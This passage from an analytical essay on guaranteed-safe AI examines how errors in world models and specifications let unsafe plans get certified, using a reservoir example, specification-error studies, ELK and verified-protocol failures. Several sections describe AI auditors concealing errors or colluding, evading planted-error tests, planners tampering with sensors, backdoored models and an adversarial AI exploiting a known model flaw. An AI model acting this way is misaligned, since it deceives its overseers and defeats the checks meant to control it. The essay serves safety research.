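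### Errors in machine-written specifications

Evidence about the machines' share of the work comes mostly from software. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models write formal specifications for 3,037 exercises from the programming-problem website LeetCode. A specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. For example, a specification for sorting a list should require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. If it required only ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

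The definition of a correct output came in two forms, a general mathematical statement suitable for proofs and a version that a computer could run on examples. The proof software Lean produced the runnable version automatically in about a third of cases, and a language model wrote it in the rest. Each specification then had to pass test cases and satisfy several language-model judges, whose tasks included comparing it with the original problem. About 35 per cent of the exercises passed every stage at the first attempt, and the models could repair most of the others within two rounds.

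Errors remained after all this. When the researchers tried to prove that the two forms agreed, they found mistakes in 31 of the 3,037 exercises, or 1 per cent. Nineteen of these mistakes were in the mathematical statement, which the test cases did not check because a computer could not run it. Experts then reviewed 300 of the exercises by hand and found errors in 21, or 7 per cent. In nine cases, both forms contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so the proof that they agreed was valid even though the specification was wrong.

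A 93 per cent success rate is impressive for work that few programmers can do at all, but it would be less reassuring in a world model, where an error in one patch can undermine certificates that also depend on many other patches. If the same rate applied to a model of 1,000 patches, about 70 would be faulty despite passing every automatic check.

The study is more encouraging about human reviewers than the experiments with games are. After the review, Wang and colleagues proved that a reference program met the specification in each of the 300 exercises, and doing so revealed only one error the reviewers had missed. Experts with enough time can evidently review short specifications well when they have a clear description of what each one should require.

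But the auditors of a world model would not have that description. A LeetCode problem comes with a text that defines what counts as correct and a reference solution that gives the right answers. A hydrologist checking a model of a river has no such text, so she has to compare the model with her own knowledge and with measurements, both of which may be wrong or incomplete. If the model matches what she believes, both may contain the same mistake.

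Studies of how people work with machine-written specifications tend not to measure how well people can find errors on their own. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students completed formal verification tasks faster and more successfully with an AI tool than without it. However, the tasks included tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so the students could tell when they had got it right. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated how well various specifications captured what a program was meant to do, and they rated the machine-written ones highly. These ratings record the students' opinions, not how many errors they would have caught.

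### When AI assistants do the auditing

People read formal statements slowly and make many mistakes, so an obvious solution is to have AI help them. ARIA's programme page gives the example of AI assistants that help people write and review world models. This can easily become circular. If the hydrologist asks an assistant what a rule means because she cannot read it, she also cannot check the assistant's explanation against the rule.

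davidad saw the danger early. He listed AI assistants among his reasons for hope, but added that people must be very careful, because language models often say things that are untrue and reading their output "cannot substitute for actually understanding the formal representation". By this standard, a hydrologist who has only read an English summary hasn't audited anything. An assistant could still teach her the notation or point her to the line that deserves attention, as long as she then reads the line herself.

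Some kinds of help require less trust than others. Suppose an assistant claims that the model lets the power station release water that never arrives anywhere, and gives a specific sequence of events as evidence. A small program can confirm that the model allows those events, and the hydrologist can see that they make no sense. She does not have to trust the assistant, just as nobody has to trust an AI system that submits a proof to a proof checker.

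If the assistant reports that it searched the model and found nothing wrong, no small program can confirm this. The assistant may have searched badly, shared the modeller's blind spot, or found an error and not reported it. Most reports on a good model would be of this kind, so auditors would mostly depend on the reports that are hardest to check. A tool that directs attention raises the same problem. If it selects one patch in a hundred for a person to read, the safety of the other 99 depends on how well it selected.

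An exhaustive search can avoid this problem in some cases. If someone has precisely defined an error, a verifier may be able to prove that the model doesn't contain it. For instance, it could prove that all water released upstream arrives somewhere downstream. But the proof covers only the errors that someone thought to define. It would not cover an ice dam that nobody thought of, and it can't rule out everything that would surprise a hydrologist, because "surprising to a hydrologist" has no formal definition.

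Developers could also use several independent auditors. Assistants from different companies, with different training data, should make somewhat different mistakes, and one might report what another overlooked or concealed. The benefit depends on how independent the auditors are. In the LeetCode study, a model from a different developer judged the specifications, but that developer's models had also planned them, and errors still got through. Systems trained on largely the same text may well share misunderstandings, and adding more such systems would do little to catch them.

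The assistants might also cooperate against the people they work for. Eric Drexler's arguments convinced davidad that developers can make such collusion very unlikely, but davidad thought it would take careful design and large ensembles of AI systems. With only two systems, as in proposals to have one AI debate another in front of a human judge, he expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became more superhuman. An assistant could deliberately leave a gap in the model without coordinating a story with the others, as long as none of them mentioned the gap.

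Developers could test assistants with planted errors too, by hiding known mistakes in a model and seeing which assistants report them. This would give a reasonable estimate of how often an honest assistant overlooks such mistakes. It would reveal less about a dishonest assistant, which might recognise the planted errors and report only those. Developers also cannot easily plant kinds of mistakes they have not thought of.

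Ammann's approach assumes that AI agents can greatly improve work with formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted". But she acknowledges that how much they can help is an open question, and that the answer still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The programme is therefore watching whether current alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, and considering whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

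Having AI systems write the model and tell people what is in it weakens part of the appeal of guaranteed-safe AI. The proof was supposed to hold even if the AI system that proposed the action was untrustworthy. It still holds relative to the model, but the safety of the result then depends on whether the systems that write and describe the model are trustworthy.

A commenter on the 2022 post asked whether it would be better to plan for AI systems that people could trust without vetting every change to a world model. davidad agreed that he would prefer that, but he wanted human review because he feared such plans would not succeed before someone built artificial general intelligence.

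## Can testing a model's predictions replace reading it?

A hydrologist who cannot understand a learned model of her river can still compare its forecasts with the gauge every morning. If the forecasts have been right for years, she may decide to trust the model. One advantage over an audit is that the gauge readings don't depend on what she believes. Testing also takes about the same effort whether the model has ten lines or a billion.

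A machine that generates many theories can also be put through the level 2 test of Dalrymple and colleagues, which checks whether it assigns enough credence to models that people wrote.

### Credence in published theories

Suppose hydrologists have published three accounts of how rain becomes inflow on this river. If the generator gives one of them a probability of one in a billion, and no measurement contradicts that account, the generator has probably made a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently incorrect in novel situations, and this test can expose some of that false confidence.

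Passing the test can also contribute to safety. Suppose the verifier approves a plan only if it is safe under every theory with a probability of at least 1 per cent, and all three published accounts meet that threshold. An approved plan is then safe in the model's terms if any one of those accounts is right, and the generator's other theories can only add restrictions.

Testers cannot run this test where no human model exists, which will often be the case for ambitious uses. For example, a climate agent might propose spraying a new kind of particle into the upper atmosphere. Testers would have published models of the atmosphere but none of that particle, so they would have to assume that the generator is as reliable about the particle as it was about familiar questions.

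A generator built from language models was probably trained on the published theories, so it may reproduce them without judging unfamiliar ones well. Testers could make the test harder by training a generator only on material from before some discovery, then checking whether it assigns the later theory a reasonable probability. Published theories can also share an omission. If none of the three accounts mentions ice dams, a generator that never produces an ice dam will pass.

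### How many trials a bound needs

Tests of prediction can yield a number. Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand trials without failure therefore give a bound of 0.3 per cent, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

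Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. That conclusion is fairly weak, because a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test.

At the reservoir, a 99 per cent chance of a safe year required that the inflow limit fail in no more than one hour in 870,000. Showing this by observation alone would take about 2.6 million hours, or 300 years, without a failure. Thirty years of records with no inflow above 8 units only rule out a yearly chance of such an inflow above about 10 per cent. Counting the thirty years as 262,800 hours adds no evidence, because hours in the same storm are not independent trials.

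Dalrymple and colleagues mention redundancy, which could reduce the number of trials needed. If two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. If two models of the river must both approve a plan, about 3,000 clean trials of each might therefore support a bound near one in a million. But developers would need separate evidence that the failures are independent, and two models trained on the same gauge records would probably both omit the ice dam. Developers could also run three million trials in a simulator overnight, but the simulator is itself a world model that someone has to validate.

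### Why the plans are not a fair sample

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, which would undermine the million-mile test. They add that developers should assume conditions will shift, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

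A planner makes this worse because it picks the plan that the model rates highest. Suppose the river model is wrong about one gate schedule in a million, so that testers who try schedules at random will almost never notice. An AI system then searches a billion schedules for the one that the model predicts will generate the most electricity. The model is wrong about roughly a thousand of them, and if the errors make some of those look better than they are, the search may well choose one. The failure rate among *chosen* plans could be close to 1 even though the rate among random plans is one in a million.

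Testers could instead draw their trials from the planner's own proposals. The bound would be valid for that planner, but they would have to repeat the trials whenever someone installed a more capable one. They would also have to carry out the plans in the real world to see what happened, taking the risk the certificate was supposed to remove. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls the real-world performance of an agent trained in a model the gold standard for evaluating that model, but acknowledges that it reveals little about specific failures.

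A world model's predictions can become less accurate even when nothing is searching for its errors. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports an experiment in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science tasks, where world models predicted how the simulator would respond to an agent's actions. One world model stayed fixed while its agent kept learning, and its share of exactly correct predictions fell from 81 to 68 per cent as the agent's behaviour changed. Another kept learning alongside its agent and stayed at 84 to 86 per cent. The two agents visited different states, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Continued learning seems to help accuracy, but it also changes the model, so earlier tests were run on a different version from the one in use.

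A model that predicts past data perfectly might still be wrong about what a new plan would do. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), at the University of York, distinguishes predicting what is likely from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose the reservoir's operators have always opened the gates when a storm was forecast, so their records show high inflow after the gates open and low inflow when they stay closed. A model could use this pattern to predict inflow very well for thirty years. A planner that relied on the model would keep the gates shut to prevent floods, even though closing them doesn't reduce inflow.

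Zou adds that today's learned world models often leave operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints outside the model. A vehicle validated in good visibility has to detect when visibility has become too poor for that validation to apply and work out how this affects safety, but a good average score on past journeys does not show that it can do so.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (July 2026) ties validation to a model's intended use. Before anyone trusts a system, its deployer would have to establish that the learned environment is valid for that use, because an error in a widely reused environment can spread to every certification based on it. The deployer would also have to state where the environment stops being reliable and what the system does when it reaches that limit. This standard is sensible, and developers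 could plausibly meet it for a warehouse robot. It is much harder to meet in ambitious versions of guaranteed-safe AI, where the intended use is to judge whatever plans a very capable system produces.

Someone could also deliberately build a flawed model that passes its tests. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that an AI model can contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. They are discussing the AI systems under test, but an untrustworthy modeller could also hide a backdoor in a world model that is a neural network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that sampling is more acceptable for nature than for a trained network, because training has heavily optimised the network's parameters to look good to people, possibly to fool them, and nature's parameters have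 not been optimised in this way.

ARC's researchers are therefore looking for ways to use a network's internal structure to estimate how often it fails, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. They have a method that, on average over random weights, estimates the average output of one simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks contain structure that such methods miss, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to supply that structure to the methods in even one non-trivial case. The approach also needs a mathematical function that scores the network's outputs. To score a world model's accuracy in situations nobody has observed, that function would have to contain another model of the world.

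### Good predictions from the wrong model

Researchers have trained networks in small worlds whose true model they know, to test whether good predictions show that a network has learned that model. In an early example, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. A network trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal turn, and 97 per cent of the routes it planned between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

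The researchers then tested whether the network behaved as if it had a map. If two routes to the same destination reach the same corner, the legal ways to continue from there are the same. The network often accepted a continuation after one route but rejected it after the other. It scored 0.10 on this test, where the true map scores 1. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 8 per cent.

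The paper uses a variant of Connect Four to explain how testing single steps can miss such a fault. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions can allow the same moves for a long time before the difference between them affects which moves are legal. Similarly, a river model could predict every next hour correctly in a test and still be wrong about the third day of a flood. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports a related pattern for agents that operate computers, where models identify the next state fairly reliably but do much worse on whole procedures.

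In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. Three ignored distance altogether. A comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

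The network did its original job of predicting positions very well, but a safety specification may concern something the tests never measured. For example, a model that predicts a reservoir's level to the millimetre could still be useless for a specification about the pressure on the dam wall.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 separate labels, and the network had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring values. The researchers used ordinary numbers instead, in a somewhat simpler set-up, and varied how many past positions the network was given. With two, its internal values encoded the force almost perfectly. With 100, they encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's geometric account of orbits, and represented the force less precisely.

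The network with the longer view also made the better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by prediction error would therefore have picked the curve-fitter. That would be fine as long as each planet kept following an undisturbed ellipse, but the ellipse would no longer be a good guide if a passing star disturbed the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the underlying mechanism to handle situations far outside its training data, and they call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

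The newest result on the Manhattan networks partly conflicts with the earlier finding. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of a network from the 2024 study, one trained on random walks through the city. When the original researchers reconstructed a map from this network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations, but Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful map inside the network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal values at least 90 per cent of the time. When they altered those values to move the taxi to another corner, the network usually produced a turn that suited the new corner.

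The model's mistakes came mainly from failing to track the taxi's position. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one could become too weak to stand out. This happened especially when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, which was the case in 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test data. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

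So bad behaviour does not prove that a network has a bad map. However, in the network trained on shortest routes, which had the 97 per cent success rate, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections from its internal values to the same standard. Even the good map gives limited assurance of safety, because a model that loses track of its position also makes false predictions, and the network with this map did so in conditions that its training had hardly covered. The researchers could also compare their findings with a street map of Manhattan, but nobody has a comparable map of an economy or a human body.

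### When every reading is right

People might be unable to tell whether a plan is safe even if a model predicts every sensor reading correctly in all conditions. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center introduced this problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A short summary on LessWrong, also titled *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes a network that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for futures that look good on camera. Some plans do this by tampering with the cameras. The network's internal values may represent the tampering, but the predicted picture does not show it.

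Suppose the reservoir's level gauge uses a float. Under plan A, the gates open and the water falls to 88 units. Under plan B, debris traps the float at 88 while the water rises to 104. An accurate model correctly predicts a reading of 88 for both plans. Three million such trials would produce a perfect score, because the test compares predicted readings with actual ones, and nobody has measured the water any other way.

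One proposed approach, listed by the Longterm Wiki, is to train a second network, a "reporter", to translate the first network's internal values into statements that people can understand. To train it to answer whether the water is below 100, for example, the developers need correct answers, which they have only for cases they can check themselves. In all of those cases, a reporter that reads off what the first network represents about the water will be right, but so will one that predicts what a person looking at the gauge would conclude. The two get identical scores in training and give different answers only in cases like plan B, where the developers have no correct answer to train on.

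More sensors would help, and so would sending someone to look at the water. But each check just adds another reading that has to look good, and a planner with enough options may find a plan that passes every check.

Another idea, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, is to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons. It would distinguish a reading of 88 caused by a trapped float from one caused by low water. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

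### Building a readable model instead

Dalrymple's plan avoids the problem by having people and machines build a model that people can read, instead of an opaque one that they have to question. In a readable model, the water level and the gauge reading are separate variables connected by a rule, so the specification can refer to the level itself. If the rule allows for a trapped float, plan B fails verification, because the water in the model is at 104 whatever the gauge shows. Dalrymple says in a footnote to his 2022 post that checking a plan against the entire formal model already rules out tampering with physical sensors.

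He also expected the model to need little knowledge that people lack. In the comments, he wrote that building it would mostly consolidate science that people already understand, while engineering would require ingenuity at much faster than human speed. On this view, the AI system's most surprising insights would go into its plans, which a verifier can check without anyone understanding them. He allowed that an AI system could sometimes deduce that the real dynamics must differ from the best human theory, but his intuition was that such cases are few.

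Much depends on that intuition. The commenter he was answering thought the central problem was building a system that gains new understanding in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing people. If a medical agent proposes a drug that works through an unknown mechanism, a model limited to existing science cannot show that the drug is safe. Either the agent does without the drug, or the model has to include the mechanism, even if no one understands it.

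Once people can no longer read the model, it loses much of its advantage over an opaque network. A machine-written program of a billion lines might contain a variable called "level", but the name doesn't guarantee what the variable represents. If the modeller fitted it to thirty years of gauge readings, it may represent the gauge reading rather than the actual level. If the gauge has always worked, the reading and the level agree in every record, so no test on those records can show which one the variable represents. A proof that "level" stays at or below 100 would then be a valid proof about the gauge reading, and plan B would still get its certificate.

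A model of this kind still has advantages. It is separate from the AI system that proposes the plans, it can stay fixed while people test it, and a verifier can prove properties of the whole model. People might need to understand only the few variables that the specification mentions, but what "level" stands for depends on the rules that set its value, and those rules may involve the gauge, the gates, the river and the power station upstream. To be sure that "level" stands for the water level, someone would have to follow the rules through parts of the model that nobody can read.

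## How does an error in the model lead to a certified but unsafe output?

Any errors that both reading and testing miss will still be in the world model when the AI system starts work. Many will do no harm, but the reservoir example shows how one could.

The model caps inflow at 8 units an hour, but in a warm spring after a snowy winter the river can bring 12. Nobody has noticed, because the human operators have always kept the level at about 80, and even 12 units would raise it only to 92.

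An AI system then takes over, with instructions to store as much water as it can. It looks for the highest level that will get a certificate, which is 92, because 92 + 8 = 100. The proof is valid, so the gatekeeper approves the plan and the reservoir fills. One warm afternoon the snow melts. The backup controller orders the gates to open, but they take an hour to respond, and by then the level is 104.

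The proof checker made no mistake, since 92 + 8 is 100. The backup controller also worked, but the claim that a level of 92 leaves it enough time came from the same world model. The AI system did not have to be malicious or careless. It followed its instructions, and 92 was the best level it could get approved.

With inflows of up to 12, any level up to 88 is safe. The model's only error is therefore to approve levels between 88 and 92. An AI system that picked certified levels at random would choose one of these unsafe levels about 4 per cent of the time, but a system that maximises the level does so every time.

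This happens because of the safety margin, the gap between the limit of 100 and the highest level possible under the model. At a level of 80, the model's maximum is 88, which leaves a margin of 12 units, far more than enough to absorb an error of 4. At 92 there is no margin. Keeping a margin usually means giving something up (here, water that the reservoir could have stored), so a planner judged only on results will use up the margin wherever the specification permits. The operators' habit had protected the town downstream from a flood that nobody had modelled, and the certificate gave everyone a reason to drop the habit.

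### Kinds of error

A model can be wrong in several ways that lead to the same result.

| Error | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Omitted variable | The model has a correct limit for rain, 8 units, but leaves out snow, which can add 4. |
| Wrong parameter | The model includes snow, but with a limit of 1 unit instead of 4. |
| False independence | Heavy rain and rapid melting each happen on 1 per cent of days, so the model expects both together on one day in 10,000. But warm rain melts snow, and half of the days with heavy rain also bring rapid melting. The real figure is one day in 200. |
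| Wrong initial state | The gauge reads 90 when the water stands at 95. The model certifies 90 + 8 = 98, and the level reaches 103. |
| Changed meaning | The specification's author wrote "level" for the water at the dam. In a later version of the model, the word stands for the average across the lake. In a strong wind the average is 97 while the water at the dam is at 102. |

An omitted variable is harder for a reviewer to spot than a wrong parameter, because it doesn't appear anywhere in the model. A false assumption of independence is often just as hard to see, because the modeller multiplies the probabilities of rain and melting without stating that the two are unrelated.

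A change of meaning differs from the other errors, which break the premise of coverage because something can happen that the model rules out or treats as too unlikely. When "level" comes to mean the average level, the model may still be right about the whole lake, but adequacy fails because a course of events can now meet the specification and still flood the town. A hydrologist who compares the model with the lake will find nothing wrong, and neither will someone who rereads the specification, because its wording has not changed. In Dalrymple's workflow, the people who write the specification adapt it whenever the model changes, but here the old formula still runs, so nothing prompts them to look.

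Errors that are harmless one at a time can also add up. Suppose the gauge reads 88, so the model allows a level of 96 and leaves a margin of 4. A gauge that reads 3 units low would do no damage by itself, nor would an inflow limit that is 2 units too low, but together they put the level at 101, above the limit of 100. Reviewers who dismiss an error as too small to matter are therefore assuming that it and any errors they have not found will together stay within the margin.

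An error in the model's maximum inflow is dangerous only if the maximum is too low. If the model allowed an inflow of 15 when the river never brings more than 12, the only effect would be that the reservoir stored less water than it could.

### How small errors accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues show that a policy certain to be safe in the model has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe in the world, if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps. When the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time at each step (ε = 0.001), the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. At that error rate, the guarantee stays above 99 per cent for ten steps and drops below 90 per cent after about 105.

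The formula multiplies the chances of being right at each step, which is valid if ε is the chance of an error *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at any particular step, the formula can overstate the chance that the model is right throughout. Suppose a power station upstream flushes its tunnels for one unannounced hour a year, and the model leaves this out. The chance of a flush in any particular hour is one in 8,760. For a whole year the formula again gives 37 per cent, but the model is certain to be wrong once. Without an assumption about how errors are spread over time, the most anyone can conclude is that the chance of no error is at least 1 − nε, which in this case is zero.

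Errors can also be correlated across steps, in which case the formula overstates the risk. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a parameter was set wrongly, and that a wrong value would make every step wrong. The chance of an error at each step is still 0.001, but the model has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right throughout. The same ε can therefore give a strong guarantee or none at all, depending on the kind of error.

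### When a planner searches through the errors

A more serious limitation of the formula is that people usually estimate ε from past operation or randomly chosen plans, which don't represent the plans a planner chooses.

Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 1,000, and the error makes that plan look better than all the others. The average error is 0.1 per cent, but an AI system that compares all 1,000 plans will always choose the misjudged one. For the chosen plan, ε is 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

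The danger grows with the number of plans the AI system considers. If each plan independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being misjudged, the chance that a search includes at least one misjudged plan is as follows.

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one is misjudged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If misjudged plans always look best, these are also the chances that the AI system chooses one. A more capable planner can therefore make the outcome less safe, even though the model, specification and checker have not changed.

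The risk remains even if only some errors make a plan look best. Many errors make a plan look worse than it is, and the planner will ignore those plans. But if only one misjudged plan in ten looks best, the planner runs the same risk by searching ten times as many plans, which is a modest obstacle for a fast computer.

Certification can concentrate errors even if nobody is looking for the best plan. Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 plans for a difficult task, and only 1,000 are safe. The verifier certifies all the safe ones, but because of errors in the model it also certifies 1 per cent of the 99,000 unsafe ones, which is 990 plans. Almost half of the certified plans are then unsafe, although the model was wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of the 100,000 plans. The unsafe share is largest for tasks where safe plans are rare, which are presumably the tasks where people most want a guarantee.

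Researchers in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error, call the general problem model exploitation. Some of the 2026 experiments with learned world models are consistent with it. The fixed model's loss of accuracy in ScienceWorld is fairly weak evidence, because the agent may have moved into unfamiliar situations without being drawn to the model's mistakes. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* is more relevant, because accuracy on random moves did not guarantee good play there.

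Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the same danger in specifications. They write that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once an AI system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to restrain a strong planner. This must also be true of the world model, because a plan's certificate depends on both, and a mistake in either is enough to let an unsafe plan through.

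So far the AI system has come across the error by searching, but it might also know about the error already. An AI system that has read the weather forecast and the literature on snowmelt could know that 12 units are on their way, even if the world model has no snow in it. If it aimed to cause a flood, it could wait for the right week, propose a level of 92 and submit a valid proof. The gatekeeper is meant to make such a system safe to use without trusting it, so its designers can't dismiss this case as far-fetched. Dalrymple and colleagues object to safety testing partly because an adversary could be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The same concern applies to auditing a world model, since an adversary could be better than the auditors at finding its mistakes. The proof checker would still accept a valid proof that relies on a false premise already in the model.

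### Valid proofs about systems that failed

Computer security researchers have the most experience with this problem, because they have been proving properties of protocols for decades while other people tried to break them. In the best-known cases, the failure usually came from something outside the proof.

**The Needham–Schroeder protocol.** In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two network users to confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a secret random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with Alice's number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for him. Nobody else could have read the numbers, so it seems that each must be talking to the other.

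The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol had been public for 17 years before anyone broke it. Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes the attack, which a program can find by searching every possible run of a small model of the network. Alice first contacts Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user. Charlie decrypts her message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it under Alice's name. Bob's reply includes a number and is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie can't read it, but he can forward it to her. She thinks the reply is Charlie's own, so she decrypts the number and sends it to him. Charlie passes it to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice.

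The repair added Bob's name to his reply, so that Alice would see it had not come from Charlie. Lowe's program found no attack on the repaired protocol in a network with one user on each side, and he proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply an attack on the small one.

Lowe also mentions a published proof of the original protocol, which he calls incorrect. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends the protocol. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network but is not one of its users, whereas Charlie is a user. The attack is impossible if all the users are honest, so Paulson concludes that the protocol was correct by its own criteria. On this view, the problem came from a model of the intruder that did not include Charlie. Later researchers assumed that an intruder could be a user, and they judged the old protocol by that new standard.

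Paulson recounts a similar case of his own, in which he verified a protocol that let members of a group of any size authenticate one another. To get round American export controls, its designers had used exclusive-or, a simple operation that mixes a message with a random-looking number, instead of encryption. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or and thought it rather silly, so he verified a version with ordinary encryption, which he regarded as the real protocol. His proof holds for that version, but in the exclusive-or version any participant who cheated could obtain all the keys the protocol distributed in that run.

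Paulson left out the part his methods could not handle. Modellers of rivers or economies will probably do the same, and there is no reason to think that the things hardest to formalise are the least dangerous.

Paulson also recalls that Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, warned him never to forget "Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail". Paulson considers these irrelevant to cryptographic protocols, which is fair, because a proof about a protocol is only meant to cover the messages. A guarantee that an AI system will not harm anyone has to cover much more. If the system could cause harm by getting somebody to bribe or blackmail an operator, the definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to include that possibility.

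In 2017, practically every protected Wi-Fi network relied on the WPA2 standard or its predecessor. Researchers had proved that WPA2's handshake, in which a phone and a router agree on a key, keeps the key secret, and that the encryption that uses the key is secure. But Vanhoef (2017) points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had proved that the combination was secure.

The encryption is safe only if the phone never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. The phone installs the key after the third message of the handshake and then starts counting packets. Messages sometimes get lost, so the router resends the third message if it gets no answer. The phone then reinstalls the same key and restarts the count. An attacker within range can trigger this and use the repeated numbers to decrypt some of the traffic. According to the slides titled *key reinstallation attacks*,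 the proofs did not model retransmission.

Neither proof was wrong. The attack doesn't reveal the key that the phone and the router agreed on, so even the conclusion about the handshake remained true. But that conclusion wasn't enough to keep the traffic private. The hydrologist's and the electrical engineer's patches of the river model had the same problem.

Nobody found the flaw for more than ten years. Vanhoef noticed it while putting off work on another paper, in code that he says he had already read a hundred times. Researchers later built a formal model in which an attacker can exploit repeated packet numbers. The attack appears in that model, and they were able to prove that certain repairs prevent it. Formal methods could describe the problem, but someone first had to know to include it in the model.

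In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs that keep data consistent across several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. Even mature unverified programs of this kind have many protocol bugs. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for such bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none, but they found 16 bugs outside those protocols.

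Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One system, for example, relied on each user request arriving in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in two. Another depended on a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate that arrived late could overwrite newer data with old.

Two more bugs were in the specifications, which define what the proofs must establish. One specification, for instance, did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program, so the certificate itself was unreliable. The other bugs left the proofs valid under their assumptions.

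This result is fairly encouraging because verification removed the bugs from the most difficult part of each program, and the remaining errors were mostly in interface code that typically ran to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those parts that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They warn against generalising from three research prototypes. Almost every line of a world model of an economy would be an assumption about the outside world, so it is also unclear whether its errors would be concentrated in a similarly small region.

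Hardware raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the machines that ran them. They suggest extending the proofs to sensors, memory and processors. This would remove some assumptions but add more physics to the model, which somebody would then have to check.

### Do stated assumptions help if nobody can read them?

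Proponents answer that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

This is probably right about *ensuring* safety, but people can be safe without having ensured it. The operators who kept the reservoir at 80 had no model of snowmelt and could not have proved anything about it, yet the town stayed dry. The choice between two methods should depend on how often each will fail in practice. A method that replaces a wide safety margin with a certificate could fail more often than the habit it replaced, even if its assumptions are much clearer.

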